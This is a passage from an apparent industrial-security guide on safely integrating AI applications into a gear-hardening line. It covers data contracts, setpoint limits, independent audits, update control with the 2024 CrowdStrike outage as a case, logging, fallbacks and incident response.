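The last row matters most on the gear line. An engineer can change a controller value from "read" to "read and write" in the platform's connector, and B needs this for only one value, the requested setpoint. The owner can block writes to all other values in the controller's own settings, so that an intruder who changes the connector's configuration still cannot write to them.

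Applications can also harm one another by using up shared resources. According to the manual, one supported device had 8 GB of memory, left about 6 GB for applications and could run eight at once. The owner should cap each application's memory and processor time, because otherwise a fault in a minor application could delay A's messages to B.

According to the manual, customers must not operate the devices in "zero trust networks". The term normally describes networks in which no device is trusted merely because it is inside the network. Siemens probably means networks that contain untrusted systems, since it also requires a protected zone free of such systems. Under either reading, the devices need a secure network around them in addition to their built-in defences.

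The manual is six years old, and the platform has changed. ChemXplore's *Siemens expands Industrial Edge for enhanced data and AI integration* reports that Siemens planned to release security functions from IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the series that covers components, in the second half of 2026. The division of responsibility between Siemens and the customer has probably changed less. Siemens' *Security Information for Industrial Edge Apps* still makes the customer responsible for firewalls, user rights, the controllers' read and write access levels, and clock synchronisation. Without synchronised clocks, the recipient of a message cannot tell whether it is late.

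### Sending data out without letting anyone in

Supplier A wants photographs from the line, and plants commonly provide them by giving the supplier remote access. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes the data out or passes it to an intermediary, so that nobody outside has standing access to the OT network. For transfers to business networks, it recommends one-way links and a staging area that keeps an audit record.

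On the gear line, a program inside the plant could copy selected photographs to a staging server each night, and supplier A would collect them there. The firewall would block every connection that starts outside. The owner could also see which photographs had left.

This arrangement does not suit an application that runs in a supplier's cloud and sends setpoints, because the setpoints have to enter the plant. The simplest solution for B is to run it on the edge device. If B had to run in the cloud, a program in the plant could fetch each requested setpoint from there. No outside system could then open a connection to the plant, but a wrong or malicious setpoint could still arrive in the reply.

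### What A and B need to agree on

The integrator has to write an agreement between applications A and B about the defect rate, because the Margo specification does not yet cover data exchange between applications.

| Field | Content of A's message | What it lets B detect |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Gears flagged and gears photographed, such as 15 of 500 | A rate that does not match the counts |
| Rate and unit | The same result in percent, 3.0 | A switch to fractions |
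| Range | At least 0.5% and at most 15% | A value too extreme to act on |
| Time stamps | When the camera took the first and last of the 500 pictures | A late or repeated message |
| Version | Model, threshold and definition of the rate | A version that nobody has tested with B |
| Confidence | The margin of error and a measure of picture quality | A rate too doubtful to act on |
| Status | "Valid", or "no valid answer" and the reason | A failed camera |

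The numbers are invented, but the fields are based on failures already seen on the gear line. If supplier A switched from percentages to fractions, it would report a 3% defect rate as 0.03. A range check of 0 to 100 would accept that value, because 0.03% is a possible defect rate. B can catch the mistake by dividing 15 by 500 itself.

At the normal rate of 2.93%, A flags about 15 gears in 500, but chance alone can put that count anywhere between about 7 and 22, or 1.4% and 4.4%. Without this margin of error, B would keep adjusting the furnace in response to noise.

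A statistical margin does not help when A misjudges the gears. With oil on the lens, the rate would be 5.9%, well outside the normal variation. A's own confidence scores might not help either. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that classifiers often fail silently, with confident but incorrect outputs. A should therefore also report something that does not depend on its model, such as the sharpness of a reference mark that is always in the picture and that oil would blur.

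The version field catches changes that no range check can detect. If B accepts only versions that the integrator has tested with it, it will ignore the rate from a retrained model that counts scratches, and also the rate from the better detector that would have doubled the number of cracked gears found. This works only if supplier A changes the version label whenever it changes a threshold, a requirement that the sample contract's notice of changes should cover.

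Programmers call such an agreement a contract, in which each program declares what it requires and what it guarantees. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system that would automatically check, before a workflow enters a shared library, that each step's guarantee satisfies the next step's requirement. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi work for a healthcare software company and have not yet evaluated that part of the system. An integrator can make the same comparison by hand. If A guarantees a rate over 500 gears and B requires one over a whole shift, the integrator will see the mismatch in the two documents before anyone connects the applications.

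### Well-formed messages with nothing useful in them

Software can easily check that a message has all its fields and that each contains the right kind of value. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested how much such a check reveals in a three-stage chain where a language model, GLM-5.2, made a decision, audited it and dealt with any problems. Rahman ran each of 60 cases, drawn from consumer complaints about financial companies, through the chain four times. The evidence was intact in one run. In the others, it had lost detail through compression, had parts missing or contained contradictions.

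| | Intact evidence | Damaged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed outputs, by stage and type of damage | 42–52% | 53–88% |
| Outputs that met the success criterion | 42–52% | 0% |

A format check would have rated the chain higher with damaged evidence than with intact evidence. This difference is less striking than it looks because the chain often failed to produce well-formed output even with intact evidence. The comparison also comes from a single run of one model.

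The study counted an output as a success if it was well-formed and the model itself judged it valid. Nobody independently checked the answers. The zeros may therefore mean that the model correctly declined to vouch for conclusions from bad evidence. If so, the outputs contained a warning, and a program that checked only the format would have passed them on. The study does not show how often well-formed outputs are wrong, but it gives a good reason to read the status field.

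Detecting a problem did not fix it either. When the evidence was damaged, the audit stage flagged this in all 141 of its well-formed outputs, but none of the last stage's 112 well-formed outputs recorded a recovery. Similarly, B can detect that A has no valid answer but cannot clean the lens, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the furnace should do.

### Checking a setpoint before it reaches the furnace

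Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends testing AI-generated setpoints against the equipment's specifications, as control systems already do with values that operators type in. According to Help Net Security, he also wants checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. A person should approve changes that affect safety.

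Suppose the furnace normally runs at 850 °C. The output check accepts requests from 840 to 860 °C and changes the setpoint by at most 2 °C every 10 minutes. For an accepted request, each step is:

**new setpoint = current setpoint + min(2, max(−2, request − current setpoint))**

| Request when the furnace is at 850 °C | What the check does |
|---|---|
| 849 °C | Changes the setpoint in one step |
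| 858 °C, correct | Moves to 852, 854, 856 and 858 °C over 40 minutes |
| 858 °C, mistaken | Exactly the same |
| 875 °C | Rejects the request, keeps 850 °C and raises an alarm |

The check could have reduced the request for 875 °C to the permitted maximum of 860 °C, but rejecting it is safer. A request so far outside the range suggests that something is wrong with B or its input, so it should not be used to set the furnace to the maximum.

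Hoffman's equipment limits are not enough to protect the gears. If this furnace can safely run at 950 °C, a check against its specifications would accept 875 °C and the plant would crack many gears. A metallurgist has to supply the narrower limits. The check should run in the furnace controller, because an intruder who controlled B could switch off any check inside B.

The furnace also does not respond instantly. At 858 °C, it may be heating so fast that it would pass 860 °C even if the gas valve closed at once. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' document, limits on the output alone are usually unsuitable for such systems. The document describes methods for calculating the states in which the conventional controller can still keep the system safe, so that this controller can take over in time. For a slow furnace, an alarm on the measured temperature and its rate of change may be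 enough.

### Measuring the gears independently

Suppose the camera's lamp becomes so bright that A can no longer detect cracks. The reported defect rate falls, which B interprets as the furnace being too cool, so B requests 858 °C. No check blocks the request, because it is within the range and the furnace reaches that temperature slowly. More gears crack, and A reports almost none of them. The manipulated robot arms in the acceptance tests posed the same difficulty, since their wrong movements stayed within physical limits.

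The check also does little against oil on the lens. Gears come out soft once the furnace drops to 840 °C, which is 10 degrees below normal and the lowest temperature the check accepts. The speed limit does not slow B down because B already moves in steps of 2 degrees every ten minutes. The plant would still make 3,000 soft gears before the next hardness test.

Narrowing the range to 845–855 °C would prevent this, but it would also stop B from making larger corrections when the steel really is different. The Bureau of Indian Standards' document warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter, leaving no reason to have the component.

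A better arrangement uses quality tests on the gears to limit how far B can move the setpoint. For example, the controller could let B move it by no more than 4 degrees from its value at the last good test. With oil on the lens, B would lower the setpoint to 846 °C in 20 minutes and could lower it no further until the gears passed another test. The gears would still be hard, and the alarm would bring someone to the line.

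Three measurements would tell that person most of what they need to know.

| Measurement | Normal result | Result when something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness of a few gears | Within the specification | Too soft if the furnace is too cool |
| Close inspection of 50 gears that A flagged | About 16 cracked | About 8 cracked if there is oil on the lens |
| Close inspection of 100 gears that A passed | A cracked gear in about one sample in 20 | At least one cracked gear in 95% of samples, if 3% of gears crack and A misses them all |

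A few gears are enough for the hardness test because a cool furnace makes nearly all of them softer. Cracks are rarer, so inspecting for them takes more gears. It is important to do all three tests because, if a good hardness result alone were enough, the first good result would let B go from 846 °C to 842 °C, and the second would let it reach 840 °C. The inspections should use a method other than photography, such as a dye that reveals cracks, because the same lamp could dazzle a second camera.

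### When a person should approve a change

Practitioners disagree about which changes a person should approve. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure remote access, advises isolating AI tools from direct access to production equipment and having a person approve any change they recommend for critical infrastructure. Hoffman asks for approval only where safety is at stake. Carr's rule would work for an application that proposes one change a day, but not for B, which proposes 144.

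A person can also make matters worse by overriding a correct decision. The Bureau of Indian Standards' document gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going so slowly, not knowing that there is black ice on the road. Similarly, on the gear line, if B correctly lowered the temperature because a delivery of steel cracked easily, an operator who saw nothing unusual in the furnace might raise it again.

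It therefore makes sense to involve the operator when B has used up its 4 degrees. This should happen a few times a day at most, and the operator then has fresh test results that B lacks. The document also suggests simulating the likely outcome of each decision. For the furnace, the screen could show the expected hardness and number of cracks at 846 °C and at 842 °C. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. On this line, the first step might be to look at the lens.

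### What happens when the AI is switched off

CISA advises owners to provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' document, the back-up can be another controller built without AI, or an action such as cutting the power. Cutting the power is not always safe, because some hardening furnaces contain a flammable gas that can explode if air gets in after the furnace has cooled too far.

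For the gear line, the thresholds could look like this, again with invented numbers.

| What the controller or operator notices | What the furnace does |
|---|---|
| No valid defect rate for up to 30 minutes | Holds the current setpoint |
| No valid rate for longer, or an unknown version of A | Returns to 850 °C in steps of 2 degrees and ignores B |
| Three rejected requests within an hour | Returns to 850 °C in the same way and calls an engineer |
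| A failed hardness test | Ignores B while an engineer sets the temperature and staff set aside all gears since the last good test |

The controller should store the fallback program itself, so that the program still works if the edge device fails. The controller should not hand control back to B automatically, because an intermittent fault could then switch the furnace back and forth between B and the fallback. A person should find the cause of the fault first.

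The other applications need fallbacks too, and Application A's is the most expensive. If a person takes ten seconds to inspect a gear, 10,000 gears take almost 28 hours, so the plant would need about four extra inspectors a day. It may be cheaper to store the gears until the camera works again, if there is room. Application C is easier to replace, since a planner can repeat last week's steel order.

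The owner should practise all this while the applications are working. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. For example, a furnace engineer who has not chosen a temperature for three years may struggle to choose one when the application is unavailable.

### A safety function that does not depend on the AI

On this line, the gas cut-off is the safety function that protects people. It has to be separate from the fallback, which protects the gears, and it should have its own temperature sensor and valve. Neither B nor the edge device should be able to change the cut-off's settings.

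The Bureau of Indian Standards' document sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system while it operates |
| B | Used only to develop that system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside it and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of the AI's behaviour |

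At level D, owners can apply the existing functional safety standards whatever kind of AI they use. At the other levels they may need additional methods, and for some types of AI, according to the document, no adequate methods are known.

Application B could be at level C or D, depending on the output check. Without the check, B could repeatedly overheat the furnace and trigger the cut-off more often, which is the document's example of an indirect effect. If the controller never accepts more than 860 °C and the cut-off acts at 930 °C, B has hardly any influence on the cut-off, and the owner has a good case for level D. A safety engineer would have to confirm that the check is dependable enough to support that case.

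The international document is a technical report, so it describes methods without requiring any. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that published it, are preparing a successor, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, explains that they are doing so because existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI.

| Part of TS 22440 | Contents | Latest known status |
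|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | In development |
| 2 | Guidance | In development |
| 3 | Examples | Committee draft; comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 will cover using safety functions without AI to protect a system that contains AI, as the gas cut-off does on the gear line. DIN also lists the guidance as a project. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives the date for the third part. None of the parts seems to have been published in final form, so a supplier who claims today that a product conforms to TS 22440 can at most mean that it conforms to a draft.

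### Does following IEC 62443 leave little risk?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, tells Food Engineering that anyone who follows the IEC 62443 series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only the communication that the owner has explicitly permitted, so the network blocks an embedded AI from communicating outside its zone unless the owner allows it.

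A broad reading of this claim is hard to reconcile with CISA's guidance, which does not discuss the claim but lists cybersecurity as only one of the risks of AI in OT, alongside drift, poor data, false alarms and unreliable decisions. Hoffman's checks are also based on the assumption that a harmful setpoint can arrive over a connection the owner has permitted. Each side is partly right, as the gear line shows.

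| Event | Zones and conduits | Agreement and output checks |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden component in A contacts an outside server | Block it | No effect |
| An intruder in A tries to write to the furnace controller | Block it | No effect |
| An intruder in A sends B a false rate | Let it through | Limit the change to 4 degrees until the next quality test |
| Oil on the lens raises the rate to 5.9% | Let it through | The same limit; the blurred reference mark may reveal the cause |
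| A retrained model counts scratches | Let it through | B ignores the unknown version |
| B requests 875 °C | Let it through | Reject it |
| An intruder in the office network tries to reprogram the controller | Block it | No effect; the intruder could remove the check |

The connection from A to B is intentional, and a firewall cannot check whether the 5.9% sent over it is true. Reynolds is right about unintended connections, which are a serious problem when a supplier's package may contain components the buyer has never heard of. He may have been speaking only about who can access a plant's data, which was the subject of the article.

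The strongest defence of his broader claim is that IEC 62443 contains more than zones and conduits. Part 3-3 also requires control systems to validate the content of their inputs and to be able to set outputs to a predetermined state when an attack disrupts normal operation. An owner who followed the whole series would probably reject a request for 875 °C. A mistaken 858 °C would still pass, because any rule that accepts a correct input would accept it too.

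Output checks cannot replace the zones either, as the last row of the table shows. The 4-degree limit is a few lines of code in the furnace controller, and it protects the gears only while nobody can change it. In the same article, Rockwell Automation's Lauren Blocker says that unexpected changes to process values can be a sign of a compromised system even when they come from an authenticated account. On the gear line, the owner could let B request setpoints but not change the limits, and set an alarm for any change to the limits, whoever appears to have made it.

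## Monitoring the chain, controlling updates and responding to failures

The limits in the furnace controller reduce the damage from a wrong setpoint, but they don't detect when application A has started to miss cracks. A chain that passed its acceptance tests can get worse because the steel changes, the lens gets dirty or somebody installs an update. The plant owner therefore needs records, regular checks on real gears, and a plan for what to do when a check fails.

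### What to log

CISA advises owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components with time stamps so that investigators can follow the decisions. When components form a chain, their logs also need shared identifiers, so that an engineer can trace a bad gear to the furnace setpoint, and that setpoint to the defect rate that caused it.

On the gear line, a tray number and a position on the tray identify each gear, but B acts on the defect rate over the last 500 gears rather than on single trays. Those gears take 72 minutes to pass the camera, and a new setpoint affects gears that have yet to enter the furnace. A should therefore number its messages, B should record which message led to each request, and the controller should record which request led to each change. The furnace log can then link trays to setpoints by time.

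| What to record | Invented example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | Tray 4417, position 12; rate message 90312 | Which gears and decisions belong together |
| Inputs | The photograph and the sharpness of its reference mark | Whether the picture was normal |
| Outputs | Score 0.41, gear passed; defect rate 3.0% | Whether A was wrong, and how narrowly |
| Versions | Model, threshold, image library, B's settings, the controller's limits | What changed just before the trouble |
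| Checks triggered | Request for 875 °C rejected | Whether there were earlier warnings |
| Human decisions | Operator returned the furnace to 850 °C; reason given | Why a person stepped in |

The photographs take up nearly all the storage space. At 2 MB each, 10,000 a day come to 20 GB, or about 7 TB a year. The plant could keep all of them for 90 days, then keep only the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. The other records are small enough to keep for as long as the gears are in use. They belong on a computer where the applications can only add records, since an intruder may try to delete the evidence, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM.

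### Inputs, outputs and true quality

Input monitoring checks whether the photographs still resemble the ones from the acceptance tests, for instance in brightness and sharpness. Output monitoring tracks what A reports. Both take little effort because software can do them for every gear. Monitoring true quality means comparing A's verdicts with the gears' real condition, which a person has to establish by another method, such as dye.

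| Event | Inputs | Outputs | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil on the lens | Blurred reference mark | Defect rate rises to 5.9% | More false alarms |
| A delivery of steel that cracks easily | Normal | Defect rate rises | More cracks, and A is right |
| A duller steel that A handles well | Unusual | Normal | Normal |
| A new image library makes A miss half the cracks | Normal | Defect rate falls to 2.48% | A finds 50% of the cracks instead of 95% |

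In the last case, A flags 50 cracked gears and 198 sound ones a day. Its flag rate of 2.48% is well within the range that chance produces in a sample of 500 gears. Even the daily total, 248 flagged gears instead of 293, could come from slightly better steel. The photographs look normal too, because the fault is in the software that processes them. Only a comparison with gears of known condition shows that A is wrong.

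CISA's example of output monitoring has the same weakness. It uses a statistical check to find outliers in a system's predictions of how long equipment will be out of service. The check would catch a prediction of 900 hours when 20 is usual, but it would miss a prediction of 20 hours for an outage that lasted 60.

### A daily audit of 200 gears

Suppose an inspector tests randomly chosen gears with dye each day, regardless of A's verdict on them, until 200 are confirmed sound. The inspector then counts how many of those 200 A flagged. If the inspector chose only from gears that A had passed, the count would always be zero and the audit would be useless.

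At the normal false-alarm rate of 2%, the inspector should find four false alarms on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.98. Engineers often set the alarm limit three standard deviations above the average, which they call a three-sigma limit:

**4 + 3 × 1.98 ≈ 9.9**

Ten or more false alarms are therefore a signal. If A is working normally, this happens by chance on about one day in 134.

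With oil on the lens and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average count is ten. Because the count varies, it reaches ten on only about 55% of days, so detection takes about 1.8 days on average (1/0.55). There is a 9% chance that three audits in a row miss the problem.

Checking a larger sample reveals the problem sooner but costs more every day, even when nothing is wrong. The following figures, all invented, are for a line where A only sorts gears. They assume that confirming a gear costs €1, that the line runs 300 days a year, and that six such faults occur each year. Each day of delay costs about €6,000, because A rejects 300 more sound gears than usual, each worth €20.

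| Gears confirmed sound per day | False alarms needed for a signal | Average days to detection | Yearly cost of audits | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 4.3 | €30,000 | €154,000 | €184,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.8 | €60,000 | €66,000 | €126,000 |
| 400 | 17 | 1.3 | €120,000 | €46,000 | €166,000 |
| 800 | 28 | 1.0 | €240,000 | €37,000 | €277,000 |

The audit of 200 gears is the cheapest of the four audits compared here. If a day's delay cost five times as much, an audit of 400 would be better. Where A also feeds B, the 4-degree limit on B's changes should bring someone to the line long before the next audit, but only while B is running.

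The three-sigma limit assumes that the normal false-alarm rate is 2% every day. If the rate reaches 3% on some days for harmless reasons, about 8% of those days will produce a signal. The owner should measure the ordinary variation for several weeks before setting the limit. A lasting rise to 3% would take about 12 days to detect. A cumulative chart, which carries each day's excess over to the next, detects small lasting rises sooner.

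This audit cannot find missed cracks, because all 200 gears are sound. To check for missed cracks, a worker can place 20 gears with known cracks under the camera every morning. Supplier A's model would normally miss about one of them, so five or more misses are a clear warning. A model that misses half of all cracks would nearly always miss at least five of the 20. The plant has to replace these gears when they rust, and supplier A should not receive photographs of them for training.

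### Fixed versions and silent changes

An audit result is hard to interpret if nobody knows which software was running. The owner can lock the version of everything on the edge device, switch off automatic updates and rely on the supplier to give notice of changes, as the contract requires.

A plant owner cannot fix the version of a model that another company hosts. Suppose application C sends steel suppliers' emails to a language model in the cloud, which extracts the delivery dates. The host can replace that model without changing any files at the plant, so C's version number and hash stay the same. C's supplier may not know either. The owner can ask for a dated version of the model that the host promises not to change, and for its withdrawal date. C can also process the same 50 stored emails every morning. If the answers have been stable for a month and six of them change overnight, somebody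 has probably changed the model or its instructions.

The tests to repeat before an update depend on what the update changes.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Security fix that leaves the model and settings alone | Replay of stored photographs, which should give the same scores as before; message timing on a spare edge device |
| New threshold or definition of the defect rate | Replay of stored photographs; B's response to the new normal rate |
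| Retrained model in A | Replay of recent and unusual gears; faulty values fed to B and C; operation alongside production |
| New version of B | Nearly every test that involves the furnace |
| New lamp, lens or camera | A's accuracy on new photographs, because the stored ones came from the old equipment |

The replay after a security fix is quick, and it would have exposed the new image library that made A miss half the cracks.

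If the plant has several gear lines, it can install the update on one of them first and on the others five days later. The daily audit would have only a 2% chance of missing a jump to 5% false alarms throughout those five days. The line will not process every steel grade in that time, so the audits have to continue.

The plant also needs to be able to restore the earlier version, although this brings back that version's security faults. In a chain, it often means restoring several things together. Suppose the integrator installed the better crack detector and changed the normal rate in B's settings from 2.93% to 1.95% to match. If an engineer later restores only the old detector, its usual rate of 2.93% will be above B's new setting, and B will cool a furnace that is working well. The engineer should restore B's old settings at the same time, and should practise this before an emergency.

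### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known faulty update was to Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike. Falcon's sensor runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file to extend a detection capability it had introduced that February. Earlier files of the same type had worked, but this time the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The mismatch made the sensor read memory outside its permitted area, which crashed the computer.

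The cause resembles the disagreements between A and B, because the file and the sensor followed different descriptions of the same data. Counting the fields would have caught the error, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists that check among the measures the company has since introduced.

Customers could choose which version of the sensor to run but could not delay these content files, so staying on a fixed version did not protect them. An owner who keeps application A on a fixed version but lets supplier A update its threshold file remotely would be equally unprotected.

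CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

The outage also affected manufacturers. Elon Musk said it "gave a seizure to the automotive supply chain" and that Tesla had deleted CrowdStrike from all its systems, according to Supply Chain Dive. Business Insider reported that Tesla shut down two production lines. Silicon UK's *Tesla Production Lines ‘Shut Down’ By Global IT Outage*, citing the same report, adds that some machinery displayed error messages and that Tesla sent home some night-shift workers in Texas and Nevada. A notice to staff mentioned problems with servers, laptops and manufacturing devices. These details come from three unnamed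 sources, and Tesla did not answer Supply Chain Dive's questions about its operations.

Parametrix, a cloud monitoring and insurance firm, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion. According to Quartz, Parametrix's estimates per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Factories may have lost less because most controllers do not run Windows, although many of the screens and servers around them do. The estimates leave out the smaller companies that supply parts to large manufacturers.

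CrowdStrike (2024) promised to test rolling back updates, and to release new content to a small group of computers and monitor the results before releasing it more widely. It later reported that it had introduced staged releases and given customers more control over content updates. *The CrowdStrike Outage Was Unprecedent. What Did it Teach Manufacturers?*, by the American manufacturing institute MxD, suggests that particularly cautious manufacturers could briefly delay automatic updates. It also warns against treating the outage as a reason to stop automating.

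Delaying an update helps because other customers install it first and find its faults. Falcon had millions of users, so a delay of a few hours would have been enough. If only three other plants use application A, waiting a week may reveal very little, and the owner has to rely more on testing.

### Weighing a security fix against an untested change

Postponing a security fix leaves a known weakness open, while installing it untested may stop the line or spoil gears. Testing first is worthwhile if

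**p × cost of an intrusion < (q₁ − q₂) × cost of a faulty update**

Here *p* is the chance that an intruder exploits the weakness during the tests, and *q₁* and *q₂* are the chances that the fix causes a fault before and after testing. Suppose an intrusion would cost €500,000 and a faulty update €60,000, and a week of tests reduces the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%. The tests then save an expected €2,400. If the chance of an intrusion that week is 1%, waiting has an expected cost of €5,000, so the owner should install the fix at once. At 0.1%, the expected cost falls to €500 and the owner should test first.

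The decision therefore depends mostly on *p*, which nobody knows exactly. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) announces a study of 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 rated high or critical in severity. Only 29, or 1.3%, appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The true share is probably higher, since the catalogue contains only confirmed cases and industrial victims may not notice or report an attack. EmberOT also sells OT security products. Still, the figure suggests that a high severity score alone is a poor reason to rush an update.

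Whether an attacker can reach the device matters more. Help Net Security reports that 44% of respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats named devices reachable from the internet as a way in, up from 33% a year earlier, and 39% were aware of automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. An owner should assume that attackers will soon exploit a serious flaw in an exposed device.

The owner can often lower *p* while the tests run. If the flaw is in the program that sends photographs to supplier A, the plant can stop sending photographs for a week without affecting the furnace. If the flaw is in B, the furnace can run at a fixed temperature. Delivering the fix also needs care, because many plants carry updates to isolated machines on USB drives or engineers' laptops. In the same survey, 24% named removable media as an entry point, up from 15%.

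### Equipment that outlives its support

The furnace may run for 20 years, but the sample contract obliges supplier A to fix security faults for only 10. After that, the application will still run, but nobody will fix new security faults or retrain the model for new types of steel.

Owners of older equipment already know this problem. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, in which 42% said their biggest cybersecurity risk was old equipment they cannot patch. The survey was run by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security tools. The usual advice is to isolate or replace such equipment. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns the security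 firm Black Hills Information Security, objects that plants often cannot do either without serious operational problems.

Strand's objection concerns systems that have run for decades, and it applies less to an application the owner has not yet installed. A needs only a few connections, so the owner can isolate it cheaply if the integrator has kept the list short. Spare lamps, lenses and cameras are worth buying early, because a different camera would produce photographs unlike those the model was trained on.

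The daily audit also helps the plant prepare for a change of supplier. Over 300 days, it produces photographs of 60,000 gears that a person has confirmed are sound and about 600 cracked gears that the inspector found. Another company could use these photographs to train a replacement for A, if the plant owner owns them. Without a replacement, the owner can decide in advance to stop using A the first time it fails an audit for a reason that nobody can fix.

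A supplier can also disappear before the contract ends. In a 2026 SANS survey on OT security, only 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely without their main automation vendor, and 58% said they would be out of operation within a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that only a fifth had a fully functional programme for managing such third-party risks.

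### Responding to a failure

Suppose an engineer installs a security fix at 14:00 on a Tuesday without replaying the stored photographs. The fix contains the new image library, and A starts to miss half the cracks. At 08:00 on Wednesday, A misses 9 of the 20 known cracked gears. The response could go as follows.

| Step | On the gear line |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the application's authority | An engineer sets A's status to "no valid answer", so that it no longer sorts gears or informs B and C |
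| 2. Move to the fallback | The controller ignores B and returns to 850 °C; inspectors sort new gears; a planner repeats last week's steel order |
| 3. Hold affected products | Staff set aside the 9,700 or so gears that A has passed since the last good test, at 08:00 on Tuesday |
| 4. Find the first wrong output | The version record shows the new library at 14:00; a replay with the old library gives different scores from that time on |
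| 5. Check every later application | B raised the furnace to 852 °C overnight; C counted about 34 extra cracked gears as good |
| 6. Notify | Supplier A, the integrator and any customer who has received the gears |
| 7. Repair | An engineer restores the old library and closes the connection that exposes its security fault |
| 8. Retest and restore | A passes the replay and the test with cracked gears, then sorts for a day under audit; only then does B regain control |

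The first three steps come before any diagnosis because the line makes more than 400 gears an hour. But the engineer should copy the logs and the contents of the edge device before reinstalling anything. At 08:00, nobody knows whether the cause is a bad update or an intruder who has swapped the model, and reinstalling could destroy the evidence. CISA recommends that incident plans cover both attacks on an AI system and ordinary failures, including how to bypass or replace the system.

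The logs greatly reduce the work in the next steps. The version record narrows the search to about 7,300 gears that A passed after 14:00. Inspecting them all at ten seconds each would take 20 hours, so the engineer can instead run the old version of A on the stored photographs and have staff recheck only the gears that the old version flags and the new one passed. This should find about 34 of the 38 cracked gears that A missed. The other four are about as many as the old version would have missed in those 18 hours anyway. Staff need the logged tray numbers and positions to find the flagged gears.

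Checks on the later applications should look for lasting effects as well as wrong outputs. The extra 2 degrees may have cracked a few more gears, so hardness tests alone cannot show that the gears made that night are sound. C's stock figures need correcting. The photographs waiting for supplier A include A's wrong verdicts, and someone has to remove those verdicts before the next training run.

Notification should start earlier if a lorry has already left with some of the gears, because the customer can still use the tray numbers to find them and keep them out of gearboxes. If the cause turns out to be an attack on supplier A's product, supplier A may also have to meet the legal reporting deadlines.

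Restoring normal operation can take much longer than stopping the damage. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS survey of 330 professionals (Christopher, 2025), respondents contained about 65% of security incidents within a day of detection, but full recovery took more than a month in 19% of cases. An owner whose fallback can last only two days should not count on a quick repair, even though a faulty image library is simpler to deal with than ransomware.

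### How long plants can run by hand

Only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to the OT Cyber Coalition's report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The IT Nerd reports that the coalition took the figure from a SANS survey. The coalition is an American industry group that wants operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

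SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) presented the original survey on 10 November, a week before the coalition's report. Help Net Security reported that another 34% of respondents thought their processes partially capable and 40% did not know, so the survey does not show that 85% of plants would fail within two days. The figures are also self-assessments that nobody tested by switching anything off.

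Two earlier SANS Institute surveys asked related questions. In 2023, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. A plant can practise a plan and still be unable to keep it going for 48 hours, so the difference between 56% and 15% does not show a decline. In the 2025 survey, only a third tested or simulated the recovery of their OT, and 16% said they never formally tested their resilience plans.

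Testing recovery plans seems to help, though the evidence is weak. In the 2026 survey, 27% of all respondents expected to restart their most critical facility within a day. The figure was 46% among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and had fully included OT in their wider recovery planning. Both figures are expectations, and well-run companies may be better at both testing and recovering. Exercises also often leave out the people who would do the recovery work. Security chiefs said office IT security staff had to attend 83% of exercises, compared with 58% for plant managers, engineers and operators.

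Losing only the AI applications should be easier to survive. The owner of the gear line can test this by switching off A, B and C for 48 hours and counting the good gears the plant delivers. SANS recommends yearly tests with the operators who would run the plant by hand. The trial should include two night shifts, because the only furnace engineer who can still choose a temperature without B may work days. In the 2026 survey, 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or put operations at severe risk.
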